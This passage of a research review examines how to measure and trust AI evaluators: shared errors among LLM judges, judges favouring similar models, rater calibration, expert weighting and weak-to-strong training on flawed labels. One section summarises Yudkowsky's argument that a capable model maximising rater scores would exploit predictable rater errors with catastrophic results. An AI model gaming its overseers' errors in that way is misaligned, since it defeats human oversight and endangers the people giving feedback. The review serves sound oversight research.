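All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent errors. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8% and far below the 94% that Kohli calculated for independent judges with the same error rates. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than the majority vote, at 70.7%.

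Using models from different developers helped little. The average error correlation was 0.389 for models from different developers and about 0.44 for models from the same developer, and the three most similar pairs were all from different developers. Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, one of the classifier-like judges made 92 errors on a test of health advice. Three language-model judges made the same errors in 55.8% of their verdicts on those 92 cases, about twice the 27.5% expected from independent judges.

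Some of Kohli's 51 unanimous failures may reflect errors in the reference answers. In 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the answer that counted as correct. But the main result doesn't depend on ambiguous items. In a separate test, judges picked the better of two responses, and the correct choice was fixed. The majority was right 92.7% of the time, but the nine judges were still worth only 1.99 independent votes.

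### Judges favor models like themselves

Shared mistakes also affect how a judge scores the system under test. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to accept it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a similarity score that compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance given their accuracies:

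similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this reflects accuracy, since capable judges resemble capable models, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and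 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right against 41%. Excluding a judge's own answers from a ranking is therefore not enough to make the ranking fair, and a judge's false-positive rate on one model's answers may not apply to another's.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more capable the models, the more alike their mistakes were, even after the adjustment for chance agreement. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, and they had no way to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities, so it does not establish what causes the trend. If the trend continues, agreement among judges will become less informative as their errors become harder for people to spot. (A later section describes a proof that disagreement among supervisors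 can't reveal an error they all share.)

### Who checks the key?

An answer key avoids these problems only if it is right, and most keys are the verdicts of some evaluator. Shen and colleagues, who study judges with bounded error rates, define the truth in their "gold standard" sample as the verdict of an expensive source such as a human expert. Kohli chose an older preference benchmark because some of the reference answers in its successor come from language models, which would have made the test circular.

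When a task is too hard for whoever writes the key, the measured errors are only disagreements with a flawed reference. Suppose the key is wrong on 10% of items. If an evaluator's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, it will agree with the key on

0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × (1 − accuracy)

of them. A perfect evaluator would score 90%, B would score about 84% and A 74%. Everybody looks worse than they are, but the order is right.

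The order can change if A shares the key's mistakes. Suppose A makes every error in the key and is also wrong on another 10% of items. A is still right 80% of the time, but it now agrees with the key on 90% of items and appears to beat B. This could easily happen if A is a rule written by the same experts who wrote the key, or a rater they trained. A larger sample would only make the team more confident in the wrong ranking.

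Some tasks don't require another evaluator to check the answer key, because the truth may emerge later, as with a forecast, or the tester may set it in advance, as Xin did. Other tasks require a better evaluator, which has limits of its own. Mahran says this regress has "no privileged end point", whether the evaluators are people or models.

Human raters therefore aren't by default the evaluator whose errors are known. In the toxicity data of Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, two human raters were each right about 84% of the time, but one missed 21% of toxic texts and wrongly flagged 7% of harmless ones, while the other missed 14% and wrongly flagged 20%. So a pool's mix of errors depends on who is in it, even when accuracy stays the same. The best of the three models, GPT-4, was right 82% of the time, and its errors could be measured from the same 1,000 answers as well as the human raters' could.

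People may share fewer mistakes than models do. Kohli estimated that panels of ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models. But the reference answers were the majority verdicts of those same annotators, so any mistake that most of them made counted as correct. A team that has worked with its raters for years may know how often they disagree with one another. But on tasks nobody can check, it doesn't know how often they make the same mistake, unless they are less confident when they do, which is a question of calibration.

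## The calibration of human raters

A rater's stated confidence can help a team find her mistakes, but only if she is less confident when she is more likely to be wrong. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. A perfectly calibrated rater is right on 60% of the verdicts she gives with 60% confidence, on 95% of those she gives with 95% confidence, and so on. Suppose a rater judges 1,000 items that have an answer key:

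| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 48.0 |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 66.0 |
| 95% | 500 | 420 | 84% | 73.3 |

She is right 75% of the time, but her average confidence is 83.5%. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, use two common measures of such a record. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and share right, weighted by the number of verdicts at each level, and comes to 8.5 percentage points here. The Brier score is the average of

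(confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. At 95% confidence, a right verdict adds 0.0025 and a wrong one 0.9025. The last column of the table adds up to 187.3, so her Brier score is 0.187. A perfect rater would score 0, and one who always said 50% would score 0.25.

If she had stated the true share of correct verdicts at each confidence level, she would have scored 0.178. Her overconfidence therefore accounts for only 0.009 of her total score. The rest comes from how often she is wrong and how poorly she can tell which of her verdicts are wrong.

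### When modesty is worth more than accuracy

A rater who is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). A rater who is right 80% of the time but always reports 100% confidence scores 0.20, so she is slightly ahead even if the team takes her confidence at face value.

The result can change when ratings decide which answers are released. Suppose releasing a correct answer gains 1 unit, releasing a wrong one loses k units, and each rater's accuracy also holds for the answers she approves. A team that believes the certain rater releases everything she approves, which gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2k per answer and becomes an average loss when k is above 4. A team using the modest rater would expect a loss when k is above 2.33, so it would release nothing and lose nothing. The modest rater is therefore more useful when k is above 4, but only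 if the team would believe the certain one. A team that has measured the certain rater's accuracy treats each "100%" as 80%, which makes her at least as useful as the modest rater at any k.

The modest rater has a more lasting advantage if her confidence varies from item to item. Say she is 90% sure of half the answers she approves and 50% sure of the other half, and is right at those rates. Her overall accuracy is still 70%. At k = 5, an answer is worth releasing only if it has more than an 83% chance of being correct. Releasing the half she is 90% sure of gains an average of 0.4 units per answer. None of the certain rater's approvals are worth releasing, because the team knows only that each has an 80% chance of being correct. The modest rater is more useful whenever k is between 2.33 and 9, even to a team that has measured both raters' accuracy.

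### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's confidence works this way on hard questions. In the study, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. They first stated how likely each option was. They then read an answer from the language model GPT-4, which the researchers described as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and stated their confidence again. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final probability. Half the participants also received six research questions the model had written to help them check its answer. The model was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

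The extra help made no significant difference. Participants who received it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, while simply accepting the model's answer every time would have given 75%. In both groups, confidence in the model's answer rose after the research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did convey some information. But a person who weighs evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in a false answer as she learns more. (Only 12 of the questions had wrong answers from the model, so a few misleading topics could have had a large effect.)

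Participants' notes suggest a reason. Several wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support, although they also found the subject hard to understand. Experts judged only 39% of the suggested research questions likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer, so the questions were of limited help.

The extended version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes in full an earlier experiment in which 192 people questioned a weaker model in a chat. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who used only the chat and 73% for those who first read the model's arguments for both options. Reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong, but it did not significantly raise overall accuracy. It also worsened the Brier score (0.376 against 0.329), because people without the arguments deferred more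 confidently to a model that was usually right. (These scores are high for people this accurate, so they probably add the errors on both options, which doubles the measure used above.) A good average score can therefore come from deferring to a source that is usually right, and it gives little assurance about the cases where that source is wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people to do the main task using only web search. They averaged 73%, about the same as the people who saw the model's answers, but their results varied far more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, better than all 106 main participants, while two others scored 50% and 58%. This group was small and not randomly assigned, but the pattern fits the idea that showing raters a system's answer makes their errors resemble the system's. Such raters would be poor at catching the system's mistakes, even if their average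 accuracy was high.

A 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its transcripts and found that on factual questions, people who ended up right had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who ended up wrong, an average of 4.5 compared with 5.6. They suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy depends on people recognizing when they know the answer, and it stops helping once the model knows everything they do. The new experiments tested only simple methods and people without expertise, so expert raters or more elaborate procedures might do better.

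### Severity, caution and halo

For decades, researchers in educational testing have measured other habits of people who mark essays. A severe rater gives lower grades than her colleagues do for work of the same quality. A rater with central tendency avoids the top and bottom of the scale, which makes good and bad work look more alike. A rater who shows the halo effect lets a general impression affect grades that should be separate, so an elegant essay also gets a high mark for factual accuracy.

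Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply a standard tool, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of AI output. The model describes the choice between two neighboring grades:

log(chance of the higher grade / chance of the lower grade) = quality of the output − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for the higher grade.

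Suppose the other three terms add up to 1. If a rater with a severity of 0 gives one of these two grades, it will be the higher one 73% of the time. The figure is 50% for a rater with a severity of 1 and 88% for a lenient rater at −1. A computer program finds the values that best fit all the grades at once, and the resulting quality scores no longer depend on who rated which output. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give each rater separate thresholds, which shows who avoids extreme grades. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses one set of thresholds for all raters, which is simpler but can't show whether an individual rater avoids extreme grades.

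The method requires overlap in what the raters grade. If one group rated only the first system and another group only the second, harsh raters would look the same as a weak system. The model also measures each rater's severity relative to the other raters, so if all of them are too lenient by the same amount, the grades alone won't reveal it.

The data came from an OpenAI project in which 15 trained raters scored news summaries from 19 sources on seven-point scales. Among the AI systems, the model T5 had the highest average raw grade. After adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above T5 and above the human-written summaries. Unusually severe raters, including one who tended to avoid extreme scores, had graded one of these two models. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept. They could not fit a single statistical model to all 19 sources, so the new ranking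 compares scores from 19 separate analyses.

Model judges also differ in severity, and by more than trained people do. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. On the Portuguese essays, the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, although all 12 correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). On the English essays, the judges' average scores spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the judges showed more halo than trained people.

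A constant difference in severity is the easiest error to correct. Human scores for 30 to 100 essays were enough to remove most of the error that such a correction can remove. In the worst case, the share of false fails at a pass mark dropped from 56% to 10%. The judges still disagreed about individual essays, and averaging repeated scores from the same judge made its scores steadier but not more accurate.

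Severity may also differ between criteria. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed language models on a hate-speech scale built from the ratings of 11,143 people. Nine models ranked comments in nearly the same order as people did (a correlation of 0.92) but needed much stronger evidence before reporting dehumanization, violence or calls for genocide. A single correction for overall severity would not remove that difference between criteria.

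The small differences between trained essay raters may not carry over to the people who label AI output. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that testing companies train and monitor large pools of career raters, whereas AI developers often hire annotators through crowdsourcing sites or for short projects.

### Audits that do not trust the confidence

Overconfident evaluators can still provide useful information if they are more confident in their good verdicts than in their bad ones. Choi and colleagues show how to use this confidence when measuring a system. Their experiments use AI models' stated confidence in their own answers, but the method would work the same way with a human rater's confidence in her verdicts.

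The team sorts the outputs into groups by stated confidence and checks a random sample from each group. To estimate overall accuracy, it multiplies the share correct in each sample by the group's share of all outputs and adds up the results. This estimate is unbiased even if the confidence figures are badly wrong, because they determine only how the team sorts the outputs. On a test with images, all eight models were overconfident, and their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by up to 59.6 points.

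Grouping answers by stated confidence can make the team's accuracy estimate slightly better or much worse, depending on how the team divides its checks among the groups. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of 8,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. Checking 200 answers at random, without using confidence, would typically give an estimate about 2.8 points off. Dividing the 200 checks in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.5 points. Dividing them equally raised it to 4.6 points, because most answers fell in a few large groups that got too few checks.

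### When the human labels are wrong

Like most measurements of a judge's error rates, these audits treat the human labels as correct. Choi and colleagues also derive what happens when some labels are wrong, without using data from real raters. Suppose the team measures A, the evaluator from the running example, against raters who accept 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 outputs, the raters accept 660 and reject 340, 70 of which are actually correct.

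| Per 1,000 outputs | Raters accept | Raters reject |
|---|---|---|
| Actually correct | 630 | 70 |
| Actually wrong | 30 | 270 |
| Accepted by A | 510 | 110 |

A's measured true-positive rate is 510/660, or 77%, close to the actual 80%. But its measured false-positive rate is 110/340, or 32%, compared with an actual rate of 20%, because it includes correct outputs that A accepted and the raters wrongly rejected. A's measured J is 0.45, while its actual J is 0.6.

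If the team now uses these rates in the Rogan-Gladen correction on the same system, it gets 66%, the share that the raters accept, instead of the true 70%. The error is larger on a new system that is right half the time. A accepts 50% of that system's outputs, and the correction turns this into 39%. Errors in the old labels therefore undermine the main advantage of a characterized evaluator in measurement, which was that a team could use it on a new system without new labels.

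A team that knows the raters' error rates can undo the damage. Let x be the share of outputs that are correct and accepted by A, and y the share that are wrong and accepted by A. Then

0.51 = 0.9x + 0.1y and 0.11 = 0.1x + 0.9y,

which gives x = 0.56 and y = 0.06, and so A's actual rates of 80% and 20%. This works only if the raters' errors are unrelated to A's once the truth is fixed, which is doubtful if the same persuasive answers mislead both.

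### Weighting experts by their measured record

Risk analysts have long faced a similar problem with experts who estimate quantities that nobody can yet observe, such as the failure rate of a reactor part. Roger Cooke's classical model, developed in the 1980s, weights each expert's estimates by how well that expert does on seed questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. Each expert typically gives three numbers per question: a median, a low value that the truth should fall below 5% of the time, and a high value that it should exceed 5% of the time.

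Colson and Cooke (2017) explain in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that the classical model gives each expert two scores. Statistical accuracy, the model's term for calibration, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. For example, a calibrated expert's 90% ranges would miss the truth on three or more of ten questions about 7% of the time, but on seven or more only about once in 110,000 times. (The actual score also depends on how the true values fall around the medians.) Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert can't do well just by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their statistical accuracy is below a threshold.

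This tests in the field whether measuring experts' errors is worthwhile, because the alternative gives everyone equal weight and ignores the seed questions. It doesn't test whether to prefer a known expert to a better unknown one, since every expert in these studies answers the seed questions.

Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this comparison tested the weights on the same questions used to set them and scored the results with the model's own formula. In a first attempt to test the method on questions left out of the weighting, Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended the test to 40 studies and also found that the method did worse on questions it had not used.

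Later studies had better funding and a more uniform design. Colson and Cooke set weights on 80% of the seed questions in each study, tested them on the rest, and averaged over all the ways of making that split. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the count to 42 of 49, which would have a probability of about 2 in 10 million if the methods were equally good. But the performance-weighted combinations were less calibrated on the held-out questions, with an average statistical accuracy of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. They scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower, and how much that counts depends on the scoring formula, which is still Cooke's.

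The evidence on single best estimates doesn't depend on that formula. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full ranges with equal weights and then taking an estimate, and 1.65 times as large as doing the same with performance weights. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were. Performance weights reduced errors by a further factor of only about 1.13, on questions that had also helped to set those weights.

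Critics also doubt that a handful of seed questions can measure an expert. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, while most studies have 10 to 20 questions. Cooke and colleagues tested the related doubt that experts' scores differ only by chance. When they randomly reassigned answers among the members of each panel, the shuffled panels almost never showed differences in performance as large as those in the real panels. Both results can hold, since a few questions can expose a very poor expert without being enough to rank two good ones.

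Two recent tests fit that reading. In a simulation with eight experts and 20 seed questions, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) scored combinations of the experts' judgments on new questions, using a measure other than Cooke's. Weights proportional to the experts' scores reduced the error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. The usual version, which picks the threshold that makes the combination score best, put nearly all the weight on one or two experts and gained little or nothing. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models. A plain majority vote was competitive when every model was strong, and the weights helped most clearly when the panel included unreliable members.

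## What a stronger model learns from a flawed supervisor

Seed questions and measured confidence help only where someone can supply the correct answers. On harder work, a team may have to train a model on verdicts that are often wrong and nobody can check. This can still succeed, because a capable model doesn't always copy the mistakes in its labels. In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model (the student) learns from the labels of a less capable evaluator (the supervisor).

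Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the method at OpenAI to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small language model stands in for the people:

1. Train the small model on correct labels, then use it to label new items.
2. Train a large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done (the ceiling).

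The usual score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

In one test with photographs, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or about 42%. A second student, with a ceiling of only 63.7%, recovered 58% of its gap but was right 60.7% of the time, so recovering a larger share of the gap doesn't always mean a better student.

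In the main experiments, which used models of the GPT-4 family, students almost always did better than their supervisors, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest supervisors recovered close to none of it. Students usually recovered about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task most like the work of human raters.

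Students can do better than their supervisors because they already have much of the relevant knowledge from pretraining on large amounts of text, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task to perform. Burns and colleagues strengthened this effect with a confidence loss, which trains the student toward a blend of the supervisor's label and the student's own current best guess. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovered share on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

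### Equal accuracy, different students

With unlimited labels, a student that only fits them should end up copying its supervisor. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this even with limited data. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen every item once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the recovered share by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

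Burns and colleagues then tested whether the kind of error matters. In a simple experiment on science questions, the student was a linear classifier that used all the features a language model had computed for each question. The supervisor used only some of those features, so the student could reproduce its labels exactly, including the mistakes. The student barely improved on the supervisor. When they instead trained the student on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's error rate, it was far more accurate than its labels.

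A third version combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could copy. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, because it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

A larger experiment compared six sets of labels with the same error rate for each of several language tasks. One set came from a weak model. Burns and colleagues made the other five by flipping correct labels on random items, the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the items on which the ceiling model was least confident, or the items it was most confidently right about. The recovered share varied widely between sets. Students trained on labels with random errors often kept improving throughout training. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students began to copy them much sooner than they did a weak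 model's errors.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt stating the supervisor's verdict on that item. The average recovered share fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002, and with the confidence loss it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. The supervisor was as accurate as before, and the only change was that the student could predict its verdicts more easily.

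Suppose a student trained on perfect labels would be right 96% of the time. If it copies every error its supervisor makes, it will be right 80% of the time after training on A and 92% after training on B. If it filters out every error, it will reach 96% with either. A's student therefore has to recover more than three quarters of the gap between 80% and 96% to beat a student that copies B exactly. Burns and colleagues reached that level on language tasks with the confidence loss, but not on predicting people's preferences. B is therefore the better supervisor unless the team has good reason to think that A's errors are close to random and B's are not. A's true- and false-positive rates can't provide that reason, because they don't show which cases A gets wrong.

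### When a flaw is easy to describe

A team can describe an evaluator's systematic error if the error follows a simple rule, such as rejecting correct answers in an unusual format. A capable student can probably learn the same rule, so the errors that people can describe most easily may also be the ones a student copies most readily. Students can copy errors that are hard to describe, too. In the experiment with science questions, the supervisor's errors came from missing features that have no obvious meaning to a person, and the student still copied the errors.

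Knowing about a systematic error helps only if the team acts on it before or during training. Burns and colleagues note that standard methods exist for removing known biases, and they describe their own problem as a particularly difficult case in which the bias is unknown. As with loss correction, average error rates aren't enough. The team has to know where the evaluator fails. If it fails on long prompts, for example, the team can relabel or drop those items, or reverse the verdicts on them. Adding random noise to hide the pattern doesn't seem to work. Burns and colleagues found that it made students copy the weak labels less well, especially early in training, but left them no more accurate in the end.

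Leaving items out also has a drawback, because the student then has to generalize to them from the remaining items. Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles, with correct labels. The models did well on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they were no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. In language tasks, large models trained on the easy items often did well. Dropping A's worst category may therefore be safe on some tasks but not others.

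Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied this worry to human feedback in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists reasons to expect advanced AI to be catastrophic. He wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that learns to predict a rater's answers perfectly therefore learns the errors too, and predicts high scores in exactly the cases where the rater is wrong. Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently capable system that maximized those scores would kill the people who gave them.

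*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects replies from eight members of that team, two of whom commented on this point. One mostly agreed but called the argument misleading, because a major hope is to make the oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model can't easily exploit the remaining errors. The other accepted the statement as worded but was unsure whether developers could build enough self-correction into the most important parts of human feedback. Neither disputed that the errors are systematic. The approach in the first reply would need tools that improve the supervisor to work in weak-to-strong training, where the supervisor is by definition less capable than the student.

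The experiments support part of Yudkowsky's argument. Students copied errors that were easy to predict, and more training made the copying worse. But they usually did better than their supervisors, which shows that training doesn't always reach the best prediction of the supervisor's verdicts. With limited data, a student may learn the intended task first if that is easier for it than modeling the supervisor.

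Strong models may overcome the errors of human raters less well than these experiments suggest. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, perhaps because a large language model has difficulty reproducing the errors of a small one. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier to reproduce, because language models learn from human text and become good at predicting what people will say. Pretraining may also have included the answers to many of the test questions in some form, which would have made it easier for students to answer correctly despite a bad label. The experiment with photographs avoids this second problem because its students were pretrained without labels, and they still recovered 42% and 58% of their gaps.

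### What the student cannot fit

Theory offers an explanation of when a student will do better than its labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur showed in 2024, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, that the gain depends on the misfit, meaning how much the student still disagrees with its labels after training. Suppose the student is able to represent the truth exactly. Anything in the labels that it can't fit must then be error. For a linear student and squared errors, this gives an exact relation:

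supervisor's error = student's error + misfit.

If the supervisor's mean squared error is 5 and the trained student still differs from the supervisor's labels by a mean square of 4 (the misfit), the student's error is 1. If the student fits the labels perfectly, the misfit is zero and the student's error is also 5. For a broader class of students, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit. A team can measure the misfit without correct labels, but can't tell from it alone whether the student can represent the truth.

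*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to a loss that compares probability distributions, with an added assumption about the models' confidence. For classification, it proves that the student's error can differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training reduces this disagreement, but the student can't improve greatly on the supervisor unless some of it remains.

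The same work shows that a student can inherit poor calibration. For yes-or-no verdicts, the student's expected calibration error lies within

√(1 − e^(−disagreement))

of the supervisor's. A disagreement of 0.01 allows a difference of 10 percentage points either way, so the bound is loose unless the student copies very closely. At zero disagreement, the two calibration errors are equal, and the student of an overconfident rater will be just as overconfident. In experiments with the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models, better supervisors produced more accurate students, while larger students tended to be less well calibrated.

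### Errors before and after the student

The exact relation above assumes that the student can represent the truth. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, drop that assumption and ask which of several supervisors a team should use. They divide a supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, which it inherits, and a part that it can't, which it filters out. The student also has a minimum error of its own, which would remain even with perfect labels. For the simplest kind of linear student,

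student's error = minimum error + inherited part of the supervisor's error.

Two situations with the same supervisor error can therefore have opposite results:

| Mean squared error | Mostly filtered | Mostly inherited |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' average error | 5 | 5 |
| Part the student filters out | 4 | 1 |
| Part the student inherits | 1 | 4 |
| Student's minimum error | 2 | 2 |
| Student's error | 3 | 6 |

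The student improves on its supervisors in the first case and does worse than them in the second. More detailed statistics about the supervisors don't necessarily show which case applies. Li and Cai prove that, when the errors have enough room to vary, even if you know the exact size of every supervisor's error and the exact correlations between those errors, the student's error could be anywhere from the minimum to the minimum plus the supervisor's error. With the numbers above, that range is 2 to 7.

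This weakens the claim that a characterized evaluator is predictable. With a complete record of where A errs, the team could work out which part of the error pattern its student can represent, and so predict what the student will learn. Average error rates aren't enough for this, even if they are perfectly accurate. What is learned may also change when the team switches to a more capable student, which may be able to represent errors that the old one filtered out.

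A team can't always find this out from unlabeled data by training students on different supervisors and comparing them, as an example by Li and Cai shows. Each item has three features, u, z and v, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use u and z but not v. Supervisor 1 labels each item 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 labels it −2u + z − v. The true value is u/2 + v in one world and −u/2 − v in the other.

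| Mean squared error | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weights on supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |
| Student trained with the best weights | 2 | 2 |

The items, the supervisors' labels and the students' outputs are the same in both worlds, so no amount of unlabeled data can show the team which world it is in. Yet in world 1 the team should use supervisor 1 directly instead of training a student on it alone, whereas in world 2 the student is better. The best weights for mixing the supervisors also reverse. Equal weights would give the student an error of 2.25 in either world, while the best weights for the wrong world would give it an error of 3.

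A single correct label would show which of the two worlds is real, because every item's true value is positive in one and negative in the other. Real cases may need more labels, but Li and Cai show that the number can still be small. Choosing weights for m supervisors depends on at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however complex the student is. If the labels range from −1 to 1, the average extra error from choosing the weights with n correct labels is at most (m − 1)/n. For five supervisors and 200 labels, that is 0.02. A team that knows exactly how each supervisor was trained may need fewer labels, but may still need some.

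For a linear student, training on a mixture of two supervisors' labels has the same effect as training a separate student on each supervisor's labels and mixing the students. A team can therefore train one student on A's verdicts and another on B's, then compare the students using its answer key. This comparison could rank A and B differently than testing the evaluators directly would, and the team doesn't need to describe either evaluator's error pattern to run it.

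The proofs cover squared loss and a learner that is linear in its labels, such as a simple classifier on top of a fixed language model. They don't cover nonlinear training of the whole model, which is how developers usually train language models. All the experiments used synthetic data. In one constructed set of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when the errors had structure and 0.70 when they were spread evenly. Li and Cai leave open how often real supervisors' errors have this kind of structure. Burns and colleagues' tests show that error structure also matters for full language models. But Yao and colleagues found that better supervisors gave better students, which suggests that accuracy is a sensible default when the team has no other information.

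### Choosing which labels to trust

If a student inherits only some of its supervisor's errors, a team may gain more from filtering the labels than from replacing the supervisor. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small neural network to predict whether each of the supervisor's labels is correct. Its input is the supervisor's internal activations, the numbers the supervisor computes while producing its answer. They train the network on a dataset with an answer key, then apply it to a different dataset without one. The student trains only on the labels with the highest predicted chance of being correct.

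The table gives the percentage of test items answered correctly. The "unsorted" column shows results after training on an equal number of weak labels chosen without regard to trust.

| Task and student | Supervisor | Untrained student | Unsorted labels | Trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
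| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Sorting made a large difference in the first row, where the student gained less than a point from unsorted labels and seven points from trusted ones. In mathematics, unsorted labels already provided most of the benefit. In the fourth row, trusted labels did better than correct ones, mainly because of which puzzles the method selected. The student did slightly worse when official solutions replaced the few selected moves that were wrong according to the answer key. The last row shows that the method can also fall well short.

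Uzunoğlu and colleagues report "recovery", which measures progress from the untrained student's performance, while Burns and colleagues measure progress from the supervisor's. For the student in the first row, training on unsorted labels gives a recovery of 12%. The same result would be 83% on Burns and colleagues' score, but the untrained student would already score 81%. Results from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and a high recovered share may mean only that the student was much better than its supervisor before training.

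This method does need a characterized supervisor, but no person has to describe the supervisor's errors. Somebody scores its answers against a key, and a network learns the error pattern. The pattern carried over to new datasets in the same format, such as from one multiple-choice test to another, but less well to a different kind of task. The supervisor's own confidence was a weaker guide, raising the student in the first row to only 75.1%. The method also requires access to the supervisor's internal activations, so a team can't use it on human raters. With a small answer key for the new task, the team can also set a limit on wrong labels. In one test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues set the limit at 10%, and the method met it by keeping 16.1% of the pool.

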